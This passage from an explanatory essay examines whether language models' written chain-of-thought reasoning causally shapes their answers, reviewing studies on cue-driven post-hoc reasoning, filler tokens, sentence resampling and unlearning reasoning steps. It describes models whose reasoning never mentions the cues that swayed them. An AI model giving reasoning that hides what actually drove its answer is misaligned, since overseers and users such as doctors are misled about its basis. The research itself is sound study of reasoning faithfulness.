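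Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, which encourages the model to write reasoning that justifies it. They suggest that the squares are a subtler hint that influences the answer through the reasoning. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either kind of cue, so whether it mentions a cue is little evidence of which path the influence took.

Post-hoc reasoning can be causally active. An indirect effect means that the text helped to produce the answer, not that the model worked out the answer in the text. For example, a model could choose B as soon as it read the cue, end its reasoning with "so the answer is B", and then copy the B. The text would have a large indirect effect, although the model chose B before writing any of it.

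Another problem is that Llama 3 8B often wrote empty or broken reasoning when the cue was present. If the analysis included those cases, part of the indirect effect it measured could come from removing the argument for the original answer, not from adding one for the cued answer.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis on two larger models. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata was negative on both sets of questions tested. Its reasoning counteracted the cue's direct influence and made the cued answer less likely, even when the model ended up choosing it.

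### Problems too long for one forward pass

Theory shows that a model can't solve some problems without intermediate text. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve if it writes a given number of tokens before answering, where that number depends on n, the length of the question.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
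|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems in L, which need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

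A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Such a machine can track five cups through a long series of swaps, with each possible arrangement as a state. The effect of each swap depends on the arrangement before it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't follow an unlimited series of swaps in one forward pass, assuming the widely believed conjecture that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, each step only has to apply one swap to the previous arrangement.

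The proofs that text helps use the same idea. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that they typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer, using the written tokens to record the computer's state and memory. With no limit on the amount of text, a transformer can imitate any computer program. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues that written steps allow a transformer with a fixed number of layers to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require more and more layers.

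The limits on what a transformer can do without written reasoning apply even if its parameters are ideal. The results showing that written reasoning can overcome these limits are less realistic, because they assume an idealised form of attention, small changes to the standard design and parameters chosen for the purpose. They show that some transformer could use text in this way, but not that training produces one.

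The limits also concern problems that can grow without bound. A large model may be able to follow a dozen swaps in one forward pass, and these results don't show where its limit is. But if a model reliably solves a problem too long for a single pass, its text must have carried intermediate results, so the first premise of the idleness argument is false. When a model can answer immediately, the theory doesn't determine whether the text has any effect.

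### Tokens that help without saying anything

Extra tokens can help a model even if their content is meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to produce meaningless dots before their answers. With the dots, the models solved two algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when they answered immediately. If ordinary models used words in the same way, their written reasoning could look sensible without showing the computation that helped them reach the answer.

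However, the models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training. The assistant model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 had no such training and did no better with dots.

Dots are also less powerful than words. A written word can carry a result from the last layers back to the first, but a dot can't, because it is the same whatever the result was. A row of dots lets the network do more work in parallel, but not a longer chain of steps. The TC⁰ limit still applies, because the experimenter could have typed the same dots at the end of the question. To track the cups through thousands of swaps, a model would need to write something that depended on their arrangement.

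The dot experiments support a limited form of the idleness claim. They show that the words in a piece of reasoning can be irrelevant even when the model needs the forward passes used to produce them. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary reasoning.

### Sentences that change the outcome

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for individual sentences in a model's reasoning that affect its final answer. They tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, 20 in all, averaging 144 sentences each.

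To test a sentence S, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they kept the runs in which the model wrote a sentence T with a clearly different meaning. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where A is the final answer after S, A′ is the final answer after a different sentence, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the distributions are the same, the importance is 0. If 90% of the continuations are correct after S but only 40% after a different sentence, and all the wrong ones give the same wrong answer, the importance is about 0.75.

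In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. From sentences 6 to 12, the share of correct continuations fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, and the model later worked out why its first answer had been wrong.

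Forced answering did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, presumably because the model had chosen a method but not yet carried it out. More generally, forced answers changed most at sentences containing calculations, while importance scores from resampling were higher for sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty. Once a model has written a plan, it will usually write the calculations too, so replacing one of them makes little difference to the outcome. A calculation can therefore score low under resampling even though the answer depends on it.

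This experiment is strong evidence against the idleness argument. Just before the model writes the sentence, its activations are identical in every run, and so is any early leaning they contain. If the answers differ depending on which sentence comes next, the difference must come from that sentence and what follows from it, not from a hidden early decision.

But the choice of problems favours this result, because when a model succeeds on about half of its attempts, its answer has to depend on something that happens after the prompt. Bogdan and colleagues also ignored all the text after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. So they show that a sentence can determine an answer, but not how common this is on questions that the model gets right every time. They acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with cases where more than one cause would have been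 enough on its own.

### Removing knowledge from the model

A model may have learned a fact in training, so it may still use that fact after the statement is deleted from its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model instead of the text. For each step of its reasoning, they trained the model to assign a lower probability to the step's content, then asked the question again without letting it write out any reasoning.

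They tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and used only cases where the model had originally given the same answer with and without reasoning. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of these cases, depending on the model and the questions. Planting a mistake in the text changed the answer in 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

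Some of these changes may be side effects. Unlearning a single step also changed the models' answers to other questions from the same set in about 0.5% to 5% of cases. Each piece of reasoning had about five steps, and a change after unlearning any one of them counted. If side effects were equally common on the tested question, they alone would change the answer in roughly 2% to 23% of cases. Some steps also stated the answer directly, and training a model to avoid such a statement could make that answer less likely even if the rest of the reasoning did not affect it.

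Even without these problems, the method could show that the model relies on the knowledge described in the text, but not that the text helped to produce the answer, because the model writes no reasoning when it answers the second time. Suppose a model writes that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, and unlearning this fact changes its answer even when it writes no reasoning. The written reasoning would then be faithful, because it correctly described the basis of the answer, but it could also be causally idle, because the model might not have needed to write it.

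Tutek and colleagues regard their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may have several routes to the same answer and still give that answer after losing one. This is the same problem of redundant causes, but here the redundancy is in the model's stored knowledge.

### Differences between tasks and models

How much a model depends on its written reasoning varies with the task. In work on training models to depend more on their reasoning, Swaroop and colleagues replaced individual steps with irrelevant facts. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, Mistral-7B got 72% right without reasoning and 77% with it, and replacing a step made its original answer only about 1.07 times less likely. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the model got 8% right without reasoning and 50% with it, and replacing a step made its original answer about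 3.2 times less likely.

Training can change how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. After this training, replacing a reasoning step on StrategyQA made Mistral-7B's answer about twice as unlikely, although some of this change may be because the model became worse at recovering from a bad step. Its accuracy on those questions was 84%. So we can't tell how much a model will rely on its written reasoning just from its ability to answer that type of question without any.

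Dalton swapped reasoning between three versions of the same model, taken from successive stages of its training. Each version read its own working for addition problems and that of the other two, then gave an answer. All three did about equally well with the same text, and better with text from the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore depended more on which version wrote the reasoning than on which version read it. The versions may have just copied results stated in the text, but even then the text determined the answer.

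Bogdan and colleagues studied a distilled model, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models rely most on their written reasoning, so individual sentences may influence this model more than they would most others. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that influence and faithfulness don't always go together, so reasoning that affects a model's answer may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

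### Other things the reasoning can affect

Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged may still change the model's confidence in it, as it often did for the forecasting model mentioned earlier. Someone deciding whether to act on a forecast would want to know whether its probability was 55% or 95%.

Written reasoning can also determine the explanation a user receives. Suppose a model settles on a diagnosis as soon as it reads the symptoms, then writes reasoning that focuses on a blood test. If its reply summarises that reasoning, the doctor will read about the blood test. On another run, the model might give the same diagnosis but write about the patient's age, and the doctor might order different follow-up tests as a result.

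The text can also affect later answers in the conversation if the software keeps it there. Suppose a model correctly answers 517 to our sum, but its reasoning gives the total before the final division as 1,541 instead of 1,551. The slip had no effect on the answer, but if the user then asks for that total, the model may read the wrong number from its earlier text and repeat it.
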